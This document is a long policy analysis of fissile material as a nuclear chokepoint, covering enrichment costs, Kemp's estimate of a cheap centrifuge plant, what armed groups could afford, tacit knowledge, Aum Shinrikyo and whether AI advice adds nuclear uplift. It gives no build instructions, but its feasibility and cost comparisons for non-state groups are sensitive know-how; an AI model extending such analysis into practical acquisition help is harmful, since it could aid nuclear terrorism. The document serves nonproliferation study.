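| Condition | Rich uranium ore, 1945 | Fissile material | Strong encryption | Most pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needs this kind of input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
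| No substitute | No: poorer ore | Yes | No: rival products | No: many others |
| Hard to make | Partly: mining costs money | Yes | No: easy to copy | No: they reproduce |
| Few makers | Yes, for a few years | Yes | No | No |
| Giving it away leaves less | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outsiders can notice it | Partly | Mostly | No | Rarely |
| Dangerous form separable | No | Partly | No | No |

Some of these criteria matter more than others, so counting the "yes" answers would be misleading. Guarding an input achieves little if people can easily replace or copy it. Difficulty in telling civil from military use is less serious, because it mostly means more inspections.

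### Mistaken and weakening chokepoints

Uranium ore shows how a government can pick the wrong input to control. The Trust saw that ore was necessary and that its members had nearly all the current supply, but it gave too little weight to what a rival would do without that supply. Uranium is almost everywhere, and control has depended on the difficulty of turning it into something that explodes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) repeats the Trust's mistake when it contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which it describes as dependent on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". The article is right, however, that a group of exporters can deny others a technology only if it controls something they cannot get elsewhere. Anyone who proposes guarding AI chips or model weights has to show that others could not get them elsewhere.

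A real chokepoint can also weaken, usually gradually. The nuclear scientist Scott Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), argues that enrichment has weakened in this way. The basic design of the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, dates from the 1960s. Kemp concludes from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly all states could now build one without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) summarises his explanation that the technology has stayed the same while countries' own industries have improved. By his account, access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, and 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very modest resources. He also thinks that a secret centrifuge programme is extremely hard to detect, which weakens another condition for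 a chokepoint.

Newer enrichment methods may take this further. One company proposed enriching uranium commercially with lasers, and *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2016) describes the effect on the spread of nuclear weapons as "extremely hard to evaluate".

If Kemp is right, fissile material is largely no longer a chokepoint for a determined state with a modest industry, but it remains one for a sect or a criminal gang. Whether an input is a chokepoint always depends on who is trying to get it. As production gets easier, the input stops being a chokepoint first for great powers, then for middling states, and then for poor ones. Equalization depends on whether it ever stops being one for groups that have no state behind them.

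### Natural and maintained chokepoints

Fissile material is partly a natural chokepoint, meaning one that rests on physics and industry. Even without guards, treaties and export controls, uranium-235 would be hard to separate from uranium-238, and reactors would be large and expensive. A maintained chokepoint also depends on those controls, and lasts only as long as people keep them up. The encryption rules had almost no physical or industrial barrier to support them, which is one reason they collapsed so quickly.

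The nuclear barrier has been almost entirely natural for groups that might try to make bomb material themselves, because even centrifuges are beyond their abilities. Chyba and Greninger consider centrifuges the production method most helpful to would-be proliferators.

It is less clear that fissile material has kept states from getting the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were six in 1975, and there are nine now. If Kemp is right about how many countries could build centrifuges, technical difficulty cannot explain why there are so few. Controls on technology may not explain it either. According to MIT News, Kemp found that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. He therefore suggests paying more attention to why governments want the bomb.

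The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), gives more weight to obstacles inside countries. A government may obtain a technology and still lack the practical skill, industry or competent management to use it. External barriers such as export controls and sabotage do more damage to a programme that already has these problems. He too thinks motive matters, and says that Japan, Sweden and several other countries never got beyond exploring the idea because they had no clear reason to continue. The small number of nuclear states makes the chokepoint look stronger than it is, because some of the countries without a bomb could probably have made one but did not want to.

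Theft is different because the state that made the material has already done the hard work of enrichment. A bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium also weighs less than many people. Physics helps only indirectly, by limiting the number of places that make the material and so the number that need guarding. Sastry and colleagues think the political and technical controls on nuclear technology probably deserve some credit for the absence of nuclear terrorism. Against theft, the chokepoint has to be maintained, and it is only as strong as the protection at the worst-guarded site.

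## What it costs to make fissile material

The third step of the argument is that only states have been able to make fissile material. Cost, the usual explanation, cannot fully explain this. It was a good explanation for the first atomic bombs, but enrichment has since become so much cheaper that several armed groups could probably have paid for a small plant, and none is known to have built one.

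### The Manhattan Project's bill

The Manhattan Project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, based on the research for Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit* (1998), converts this to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. In today's dollars, it would be roughly twice that. By August 1945 the project had produced four bombs, including the test device, at an average of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars.

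Most of the money went on making the explosive material. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, took 63 per cent of the total, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 21 per cent. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, took 4 per cent. (The Oak Ridge figure includes a laboratory that worked on plutonium, but this was a tiny part of it.)

The United States could afford the bomb fairly easily. By Brookings' figures, it cost about 0.6 per cent of the country's war spending. The country spent more on small arms, excluding ammunition, and about three times as much on tanks. The war left the Soviet Union in ruins, but it still paid for its own bomb within four years.

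The project also cost more than a later one would have, because nobody knew in 1942 which enrichment method would work. It therefore built plants for three methods at once. Its electromagnetic plant, Y-12, cost almost as much as its gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, and shut down soon after the war. According to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*, builders started on K-25 before engineers had finished designing the process. The National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* adds that laboratory experiments had succeeded but did not guarantee that diffusion would work on such a scale. K-25 turned out to be the best of the three, and the United States used only diffusion throughout the Cold War. A later programme could copy that choice without paying for the other two methods.

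### The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge

Gaseous diffusion works because lighter molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly more easily than heavier ones. The difference is so small that the uranium, in the form of a gas, has to go through a very long series of barriers, so K-25 had to be huge. It cost about $500 million at the time and employed 12,000 people. The building was half a mile long, covered 44 acres and was the largest in the world. The Department of Energy notes that the product came out in amounts measured in grams.

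K-25 took only 18 months to build, according to the Department of Energy's *Built in Secret, K-25 Site Would Serve Country for Decades* (2020). The government moved four farming communities off the land and built a town, which grew to more than 70,000 people in just over two years. It was one of the largest towns in Tennessee, but it wasn't on any public map. Only a government could have done this, and probably only in wartime.

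Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found from official statistics that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States in August 1945, the peak month of the war. That is a great deal for one secret site, but people often exaggerate it. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, wrote in his autobiography that the share was one-seventh. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the share of the regional supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Most of the electricity went to Y-12 rather than to the diffusion plant, K-25. K-25 had its own power station, and the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* gives its rating as 238,000 kilowatts, nearly twice the capacity of a large dam in the next county.

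### Separative work

Engineers compare enrichment plants using the separative work unit. A plant separates uranium into a product with a higher share of uranium-235 and waste with a lower share. The separative work required depends on the amounts of feed uranium, product and waste, and on the share of uranium-235 in each. It increases when the plant makes more product, enriches the product further, or leaves less uranium-235 in the waste.

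The separative work unit measures how much separating a plant does, whatever method it uses. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) point out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that it measures effort, not energy. A centrifuge plant can do as much separative work as a diffusion plant on far less electricity, which is the main reason centrifuges replaced diffusion.

Commercial enrichment plants are so large that they cost far more than the smallest plant that would matter for weapons. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, Zhang estimated from satellite images and published information that China's civilian centrifuges could do about 4.5 million separative work units a year, with capacity for another 2 million under construction. A bomb programme needs only a small fraction of that. According to Wood and colleagues, a centrifuge plant big enough to fuel a single commercial reactor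 could make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

A government can also pass much of the cost on to electricity customers. Countries with nuclear power stations can usually buy enriched uranium abroad for less than it would cost to make it. But Wood and colleagues calculate that even if enriching at home cost three times the market price, it would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of nuclear electricity. A government may think this a reasonable price for a secure supply of fuel, and it also gets a plant that could make bomb material. An armed group has no power stations, so it would have to pay for the whole plant itself and could not claim that the plant was for making fuel.

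### Kemp's twenty million dollars

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges too, but gave up because its engineers could not make them run reliably. After the war, the Soviet Union developed a working centrifuge with the help of a captured Austrian, Gernot Zippe. Soviet authorities released him in 1956, and American intelligence officers eventually persuaded him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. His work led to new generations of centrifuges in the United States and at Urenco, a consortium of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Governments paid for this development, and everyone who has built centrifuges since has started from a machine known to work.

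In his 2014 study of twenty countries, Scott Kemp examined how hard it then was for others to follow. He used the history of each programme and studies that the American and British governments had once kept secret. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he and his colleagues also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

According to Nextgov, modest resources had been enough for 14 countries, and Kemp thought that many or most developing countries could now find them. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, takes a slightly different figure from the same study in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He reports that 13 of the 20 countries built their enrichment plants without outside help, and that several of the others could have done so.

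*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Kemp gives a rough estimate of the cost. Kemp writes that by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost "as little as $20 million". That is less than the price of a single modern fighter aircraft and, after inflation, about a thousandth of what the US government spent at Oak Ridge, which had produced enough uranium for one bomb by August 1945.

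Kemp contrasts this plant with K-25, which he says used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. That figure looks much too high. Detroit had about 1.6 million people, and at the national average per person, a city of that size would have used more electricity than the entire Oak Ridge complex did in its peak month. But the contrast still holds, because the small plant he describes would need only a diesel generator.

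If the price estimate is roughly right, the cost of enrichment stops almost no government from getting a bomb. Kemp thinks technology controls also stop few governments, but he would keep them because they still make it harder to get better centrifuges and other enrichment methods. Jenkins adds that the controls slow a country down, because it has to develop everything itself and fix faults as they arise.

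### Reasons to think the price too low

The $20 million is the lower end of an estimate for a plant. A country that wants a bomb also has to pay for the years of research before the plant works, the people who fail along the way, and a supply of uranium. Kemp's 14 successes are countries that acquired centrifuges, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never tried to make material for a bomb. So the study is better evidence that a country can develop centrifuges cheaply than that it can produce enough uranium for a bomb on the same budget.

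The United States has spent far more on centrifuges than Kemp's figure, and this at first seems to be strong evidence against Kemp. The American Centrifuge, a project to build a commercial plant in Ohio, had received more than $3 billion of public money by 2014, according to Oak Ridge Today's *USEC centrifuge agreement extended future uncertain* (2014). The government later made a cost-shared award of about $150 million for a small demonstration plant there. The demonstration was to start by making 20 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, according to the WISE Uranium Project, which follows the uranium industry. The award alone is more than seven times Kemp's figure, and the plant was not meant to make weapons-grade material.

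But the American project had a much harder goal. Its machines are among the most advanced ever made, and it had to meet American safety rules and compete with foreign suppliers for decades. Kemp's plant uses a 1960s design and only has to work. A government that wants a few bombs does not much mind paying several times the market price for its uranium. Still, the American figures show how quickly costs rise when a plant has to be advanced, safe and commercially competitive.

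The length of real programmes is a better reason for doubt. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts from abroad in 1987. According to Wood and colleagues, it began testing its first complete group of linked machines only in April 2006, and these produced only minute amounts of low-enriched uranium. Diplomacy, including a period when Iran suspended the work, accounts for some of those 19 years. Iraq was faster. It started in the summer of 1987 and, with the help of several German engineers, tested a machine just before the war of January 1991, but after three and a half years it still had no plant. Both countries had foreign help, oil revenue and universities. If a programme needs a few hundred people for ten or twenty years, wages alone could come to several times $20 million.

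Kemp grants that running a research programme is still difficult, and thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this. Alexander Montgomery, who has written about obstacles inside countries, would give such failures more weight. Neither says how much such failures add to the cost. It seems reasonable to treat $20 million as a minimum and to allow for a real cost ten times as high, or more.

### Plutonium

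The wartime figures suggest that plutonium was cheaper to make than enriched uranium at the time. Hanford cost about a third as much as Oak Ridge, and by August 1945 it had supplied the plutonium for two explosions, the test in New Mexico and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Oak Ridge had supplied the uranium for one. The centrifuge has since made enrichment far cheaper, and no comparable invention has done the same for plutonium.

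Making plutonium takes both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which are expensive and hard to hide. The reactor releases a lot of heat into a river, the sea or the air. The reprocessing plant, which is costly because of its shielding, releases radioactive gases that outsiders can sometimes detect. Moving fuel between the two gives outsiders another chance to discover the work. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either had started running. Wood and colleagues consider centrifuge plants for enriching uranium much easier to hide than reactors.

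Japan's Rokkasho plant shows how expensive a modern commercial reprocessing plant can be. Its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, expected to finish it in 1997 for about 760 billion yen. By 2017 the company's estimate of the construction cost had risen to about 2.95 trillion yen (about $26 billion at the time), not much less than the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Manhattan Project. The plant has still not opened, and nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) describes its completion as repeatedly postponed.

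Rokkasho is a poor guide to the cost of a bomb, though, for the same reason as the American Centrifuge. It is designed to separate several tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for hundreds of weapons, and it has to satisfy Japanese earthquake rules. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, made the plutonium for its first test with a small reactor and a fairly basic reprocessing plant. So a determined government can afford plutonium as well. A group without a country would find it much harder, because it would need to put a reactor somewhere nobody could bomb it.

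### What armed groups could afford

Estimates of armed groups' finances are rough because the groups publish no accounts and their enemies sometimes have reasons to exaggerate. The 9/11 Commission reported that al-Qaeda had been spending about $30 million a year before the attacks, or about $40 million in 2014 dollars. Researchers at King's College London estimated that the Islamic State took in between about $1 billion and $1.9 billion in 2014, when it was taxing several cities and selling oil. United Nations monitors estimated the Taliban's annual income shortly before it retook Afghanistan at between $300 million and more than $1.6 billion. Estimates of the assets of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, reach $1 billion or more.

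The table shows how long al-Qaeda and the Islamic State would have needed to pay for various projects if they had spent their money on nothing else. Costs are in 2014 dollars, except for the American Centrifuge, where the figure is the unadjusted total the government had spent by 2014. The fourth row is Kemp's estimate multiplied by ten, to allow for the objections to it.

| Project | Cost | Al-Qaeda, before September 2001 | Islamic State, 2014 |
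|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $33 billion | about 800 years | 17 to 33 years |
| Oak Ridge alone | $20 billion | about 500 years | 10 to 20 years |
| American Centrifuge, public money to 2014 | over $3 billion | over 75 years | at least 1½ to 3 years |
| Ten times Kemp's estimate | $200 million | 5 years | 5 to 10 weeks |
| Kemp's estimate | $20 million | 6 months | 4 to 7 days |

Orwell was right in 1945 to think that the price would keep the bomb out of private hands, because nobody outside a government could have paid for the Manhattan Project. At Kemp's price, cost is no longer enough to do that. A plant would have cost al-Qaeda half a year's spending, which is a lot for an organisation that also had camps and fighters to maintain, but the Islamic State could have paid for one easily. Even if Kemp's figure is ten times too low, a plant would have cost the Islamic State a tenth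 to a fifth of one year's income. The figure would have to be about a hundred times too low for cost to clearly rule the group out.

### What money does not buy

The Islamic State had the money for only a short time. It held Mosul, its largest city, from June 2014 to July 2017, which is less time than Iraq's government took to test a single machine. The King's College researchers thought its income had roughly halved by 2016. For most of those years an American-led coalition was also bombing suspected workshops and oil refineries. A centrifuge plant is not very big, but it has to stay in one place and keep running, and the Islamic State could not have relied on any building surviving for long.

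Armed groups sometimes hold territory for much longer. Hezbollah has controlled parts of Lebanon for decades, and in 2018 American officials put the money it received from Iran at about $700 million a year. It had enough time and money to try. But Israel has watched it closely and repeatedly bombed its weapons stores, and would have had reason to launch a much larger attack if it had discovered a nuclear plant. There is also no public sign that Hezbollah ever wanted to make its own material. Hardly any armed groups are known to have looked into producing fissile material, so the fact that none has done it is weaker evidence of difficulty than a long list of failures would be.

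Secrecy matters more to a group than to a state because a state can survive being found out. After outsiders revealed Iran's enrichment programme in 2002, Iran went on building through years of inspections, negotiations and sanctions. Israel and the United States did not bomb the sites until 2025. Police or soldiers would probably have raided a sect or a militia within days. Such a group might be able to hide the plant, if Kemp is right that small ones are hard to detect, but hiding the people would be harder. Dozens of trained staff would have to work for years without any of them talking, leaving or being arrested for something else, in an organisation that intelligence services were probably already watching.

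Those staff are also difficult for a non-state group to find. A government can recruit them from its universities and factories and offer them a normal career, while a group needs skilled people who are willing to become criminals.

In 2024 the National Academies took the traditional view that such plants are beyond non-state groups, writing that these groups "currently lack the technical ability to create these materials". That judgement is about technical ability and does not depend on the cost of the plants, and the word "currently" allows that it could change. *A framework for assessing alternate proliferation pathways*, a 2018 article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, questioned the traditional view on the general ground that technology and information now spread more widely.

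The traditional view that making fissile material takes a state still looks right, but for different reasons than in 1945. The work requires a safe place, several years and a loyal, skilled workforce, which governments have much more often than armed groups do. That would remain true even if the price of a plant fell further. For now, a group that wants fissile material has to get it from a state's stocks, with or without that state's consent. Robert Litwak concludes in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that any terrorist bomb would involve a state as the source of either the weapon or the material.

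## Whether material or skill was the real barrier

Specialists disagree about whether a group that got enough fissile material from a state's stocks could build a weapon. Some think a capable group probably could, which would make material the real barrier. Others think skill and good organisation are just as scarce, and that most groups with stolen uranium would still fail. This matters for AI because a model can give a group advice but not uranium.

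### The case for material

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, published a study of how nuclear weapons might spread. The study's chapter *The Non-State Adversary* reports the conclusion that some "clever and competent" groups could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive. The office assumed that such a group already had the material. It estimated that the rest might cost a fraction of a million dollars, and that nobody in the group would need to have seen classified papers.

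Nearly thirty years later, Wier and Bunn (2006) reached a similar view in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*. They warned against exaggerating the danger and granted that a nuclear attack might be one of the hardest things a terrorist group could attempt. But they saw "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group with enough material would fail. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, later told Canadian parliamentarians that the job was "not as hard as we would like", and in the same answer pointed to how much of the Manhattan Project's work and money had gone into the material (openparliament.ca).

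The National Academies agreed in 2024. Their Finding 6-1 is that getting enough highly enriched uranium is the hardest step in making an improvised nuclear device, and they wrote that the expertise for a crude one "may be within the reach" of a determined group. But they cite Wier and Bunn for the point about expertise, so they are not independent support for it. The Manhattan Project's budget shows that the material was expensive, but it doesn't show that the rest of the work was easy, because a cheap task can still be very hard for people who have never done it.

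Not everyone accepted the argument even at the time. A review essay in the *Journal of Conflict Studies* (2006) called the threat of terrorists building a bomb from scratch "greatly exaggerated", though it also warned against complacency.

The best-known evidence on secrecy comes from the Nth Country Experiment, a secret American project of the mid-1960s. The National Security Archive (2025) describes how a handful of young physicists at a government weapons laboratory, using only public sources, produced a credible design in three years. The project concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. Keeping designs secret therefore gives only modest protection, and this was probably already true sixty years ago. But the physicists never had to build anything. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) that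 a design on paper is a very small step compared with producing the material and making the weapon.

It is also possible that few groups in the 1970s wanted a bomb, and that most stopped well before either material or skill became a problem. Neither side's argument covers this possibility. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any group had yet tried to acquire plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even though sites were poorly guarded. A 1976 review judged only eight of fifteen licensed American sites able to withstand either one dishonest employee or three well-armed attackers. No terrorist incident in the previous fifty years had killed more than 150 people, and the office thought mass killing might alienate a group's sympathisers.

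### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Anyone can copy a document or computer file that contains explicit knowledge, but people usually have to learn tacit knowledge in person from someone who has it, or work it out again themselves.

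In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley invented the cyclotron, a machine for smashing atoms, and published many papers about it. But according to the historian of science Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from someone who had trained at Berkeley.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to bombs in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. The documents would still exist, but rebuilding the weapons would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the Manhattan Project's physicists had at first expected the material to be the only hard part.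 The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Both sides cite the Manhattan Project because most of its money went to producing fissile material, but building the bomb itself also proved much harder than expected.

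Dennis also cites Livermore, which the United States opened in 1952 as its second weapons laboratory. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Dennis's other example is the Soviet Union, which had documents from a spy at Los Alamos and still needed four years to make a bomb. By Dennis's account, an American laboratory takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty such people.

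These cases show less about terrorists than they seem to. Livermore's designers failed partly because they were trying to build something completely different from what Los Alamos had made. The Soviet Union spent most of its four years building the industry to produce fissile material. The fifty American experts worked on advanced weapons that had to be reliable for decades, whereas a group that wanted one crude explosion could accept far lower standards.

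Dennis's most relevant case is Pakistan. In 1982 China reportedly gave it blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks the gift hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a weapon. If he is right, a lack of skill held back a government that already had the material. But the story of the gift comes largely from A.Q. Khan, who had his own reasons for telling it, and Pakistan wanted an arsenal rather than a single device. Dennis himself thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", which delays a determined country but does not stop it.

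### Badly run programmes

The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts more weight on management than on skill. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that scientists do good work when their government leaves them a fair amount of professional independence. Rulers of states with weak institutions tend instead to demand results by impossible dates, promote people for loyalty and set teams against one another, and the scientists learn to hide their failures. His main example is Iraq under Saddam Hussein.

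Hymans supports this with a count of weapons projects. All seven countries that started a dedicated project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he was writing, and they took about 17 years. If knowledge and equipment were what mattered, the later projects should have gone faster, since both had become easier to get. But seventeen countries is a small sample, and the two groups differ in other ways. The earlier group included the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had advanced industries, while the later group faced inspections, export controls and sometimes air raids. Bad management probably explains some of the slowdown, but we can't tell how much from this count.

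Montgomery asks why nuclear technology does so little good even to governments that receive it as a gift or buy it ready-made. He divides its spread into four stages: a country gets access to a technology, learns to use it, and fits it into the rest of its programme, while other countries react. Most accounts of proliferation look only at the first stage, but governments that look for outside help are often the least able to use it. At the second stage, the buyer gets drawings without the reasons behind them, so it does not know which details matter or how to find a fault. Building from the drawings may also require good aluminium or precision engineers that the buyer doesn't have.

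By a count Montgomery cites, governments transferred sensitive nuclear technology to one another at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. His main case is the centrifuge design that Khan took from Urenco to Pakistan. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to follow these plans. Montgomery quotes Scott Kemp's estimate that the resulting centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a simple one themselves. Libya later bought much of the same technology but never managed to use it. North Korea had more success because it chose a better design and soon made the parts itself.

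Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation. This is a bold claim, because Pakistan did get the bomb and nobody knows how Iran or Libya would have fared without the plans. But he makes a good case that a blueprint is much less useful than it seems.

Almost all of this evidence is about states trying to *make* material. The countries discussed by Hymans (Iraq) and Montgomery (Pakistan, Iran and Libya) struggled with enrichment, whereas Wier and Bunn write about a group that has stolen the material and can skip that work. The two sides therefore contradict each other less than they appear to. A shortage of skill and competent management is one of the main reasons material is hard to make, and it may also hinder anyone who steals it. How much it would hinder them remains an open question, because failed enrichment programmes provide little evidence about it.

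### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, comes closest to a real test of what stops a group from building nuclear weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a nuclear war was coming and wanted nuclear weapons of his own. The sect was very wealthy and had about ten thousand followers in Japan and many others in Russia. Some were graduates in physics, chemistry and biology from good universities.

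Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member of Aum Shinrikyo, visited Russia more than twenty times in the early 1990s. Investigators later found a note among his papers with a question about the price of a nuclear warhead. In 1993 the sect bought a sheep station in Western Australia, hoping to mine uranium there, and sold the property the following year. The plan suggests that its leaders understood little about making a bomb, because ore is no use for one without an enrichment plant. There is no sign that anyone in Russia sold the sect a warhead or fissile material, even though guards and scientists at many nuclear sites often went unpaid just after the Soviet collapse.

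The sect had been working on biological weapons since 1990 and now put much of its effort into chemical ones. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone, but members released its nerve agent, sarin, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands.

If material is the barrier, the nuclear failure is easy to explain. The sect had money and scientists but could not get usable uranium or plutonium, so it never got as far as building anything. It succeeded with chemical weapons because it could buy the ingredients through companies it owned.

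But this cannot explain the sect's failure with biological weapons, since dangerous organisms are much easier to get than uranium. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and several colleagues interviewed some imprisoned members of the sect. Their 2011 study for the Center for a New American Security found that the sect's strict hierarchy made weapons projects easy to start and fund but also distorted them. The sect relied on trusted insiders rather than outside specialists. This is close to what Hymans describes in Iraq, and suggests that if the sect had got enough uranium for a bomb, it might well have wasted it.

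The sarin attacks are a reason not to put too much weight on the sect's bad management. The same leaders, with the same habits, produced a chemical weapon that killed people, because they could get the ingredients and had a competent chemist and enough time. The sect's record therefore supports the view that material is the first barrier for a group, though it also shows that money and degrees do not guarantee success in the rest of the work. Because the sect never had fissile material, its record cannot show how likely a group that did have it would be to build a nuclear weapon.

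### What better advice could change

Let *m* be the chance that a group obtains enough material, and *s* the chance that it could then produce a working bomb. The chance of both is *m* × *s*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advice from an AI model raised *s* from 20 to 60 per cent. If *m* is one in a thousand, the overall chance rises from one in 5,000 to about one in 1,700. If *m* is one in ten, it rises from one in 50 to about one in 17. The advice triples the risk in both cases, but it adds very little in absolute terms as long as the material stays out of reach. (For most disease organisms, *m* is much higher, which is one reason why people worry more about AI and biological skill.)

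This assumes that the advice does not affect *m*. It might, if a group tried harder to get the material because it thought it could build a bomb, or if a model helped the group get the material.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops on these questions in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* reports that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality material rather than hazardous knowledge. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, the Vienna Center's account of the same discussions, say that a group might be able to build a crude device from information that is already public. Experts at the workshops were therefore less worried about models explaining bombs than about models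 helping someone plan theft or sabotage by drawing conclusions from large amounts of public information. Some questioned how much the newest models add, since older software could also sift data.

AI companies benefit if their models are not seen as the main problem, and the industry forum paid for the workshops. Lackner and Kara also cite the same 2006 article by Wier and Bunn that the National Academies relied on. But nuclear specialists held the view long before chatbots existed, so the companies did not invent it.

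### Whether AI can replace practice

MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge covers both what nobody *can* write down and what nobody *has* written down. A language model learns from what people have recorded, so by this definition it should be unable to pass on either kind, but it may be able to help with the second. Unlike a manual, it can also answer questions when something goes wrong, as a teacher would. Dennis notes that the tasks requiring tacit knowledge change anyway. A standard method for copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", and laboratories now buy a machine for it.

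For another Vienna Center study, *Revolution or Evolution*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year interviewing and surveying specialists for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question. Most thought AI could speed up parts of weapons work but would mainly benefit those who already had expertise and resources. Bajema and Zarka sum this up by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser". It cannot produce uranium or plutonium or replace hands-on experience. Many of those interviewed also thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to act on the answers.

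This is opinion rather than experimental evidence, though an ethical experiment would be hard to run. Part of the argument also depends on how unreliable models were in 2025, when they often invented facts that a beginner could not recognise as false. Models have improved a great deal since, so that part is already becoming outdated, but the argument about material is unaffected. Bajema and Zarka themselves expect the need for tacit knowledge to shrink faster if robots take over practical work or if models match human knowledge in every field.

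Montgomery also expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, but he writes mostly about using it to detect secret programmes and says little about people learning from models. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, think he underrates AI. Few people understood the centrifuge, a specialised machine, whereas general-purpose AI is so widespread that most governments already have people who can use it. Companies also train their models in science and engineering because customers pay for those abilities. Allison and Herzog believe that such models may make tacit knowledge less of a barrier, and they worry about governments rather than terrorists.

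Allison and Herzog illustrate the worry with a model. It gives one score, *P*, to governments' ability to hide a weapons programme and another, *D*, to the world's ability to find one. *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50. *D* rises in occasional steps, while *P* follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, at a rate that depends on progress in AI. The more *P* gains on *D*, the less likely anyone is to discover a secret programme. The model assumes one attempt every twenty years. The chance of at least one undetected attempt in the next ten years is then 16 per cent if AI improves slowly, 23 per cent if it improves steadily and 33 per cent if it improves very fast. If governments also become bolder as detection falls behind, the last figure rises to 76 per cent. A large early investment in detection nearly removes the risk if AI improves slowly. If AI improves very fast, the same investment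 hardly changes the 33 per cent figure but lowers the 76 per cent figure to 59.

Allison and Herzog offer this model to organise the problem, not to forecast. They assume that progress in AI raises *P*, so the model cannot test whether AI replaces skill. They recognise that physics and the supply of material limit what a clever adviser can achieve, and they represent those limits with a ceiling of 120. But that ceiling is more than twice the present level of detection, so the limits take effect late. With a ceiling of 50, governments trying to hide a programme would never overtake detection, however good AI became. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumed importance of material, which is the point in dispute.

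### How developers screen nuclear questions

Developers find nuclear risks harder to test for than biological ones. American law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. A company can't simply write a list of dangerous questions and correct answers to test its model with. The Frontier Model Forum adds that details of how sites protect their material are also secret, so companies don't know which answers would help a thief.

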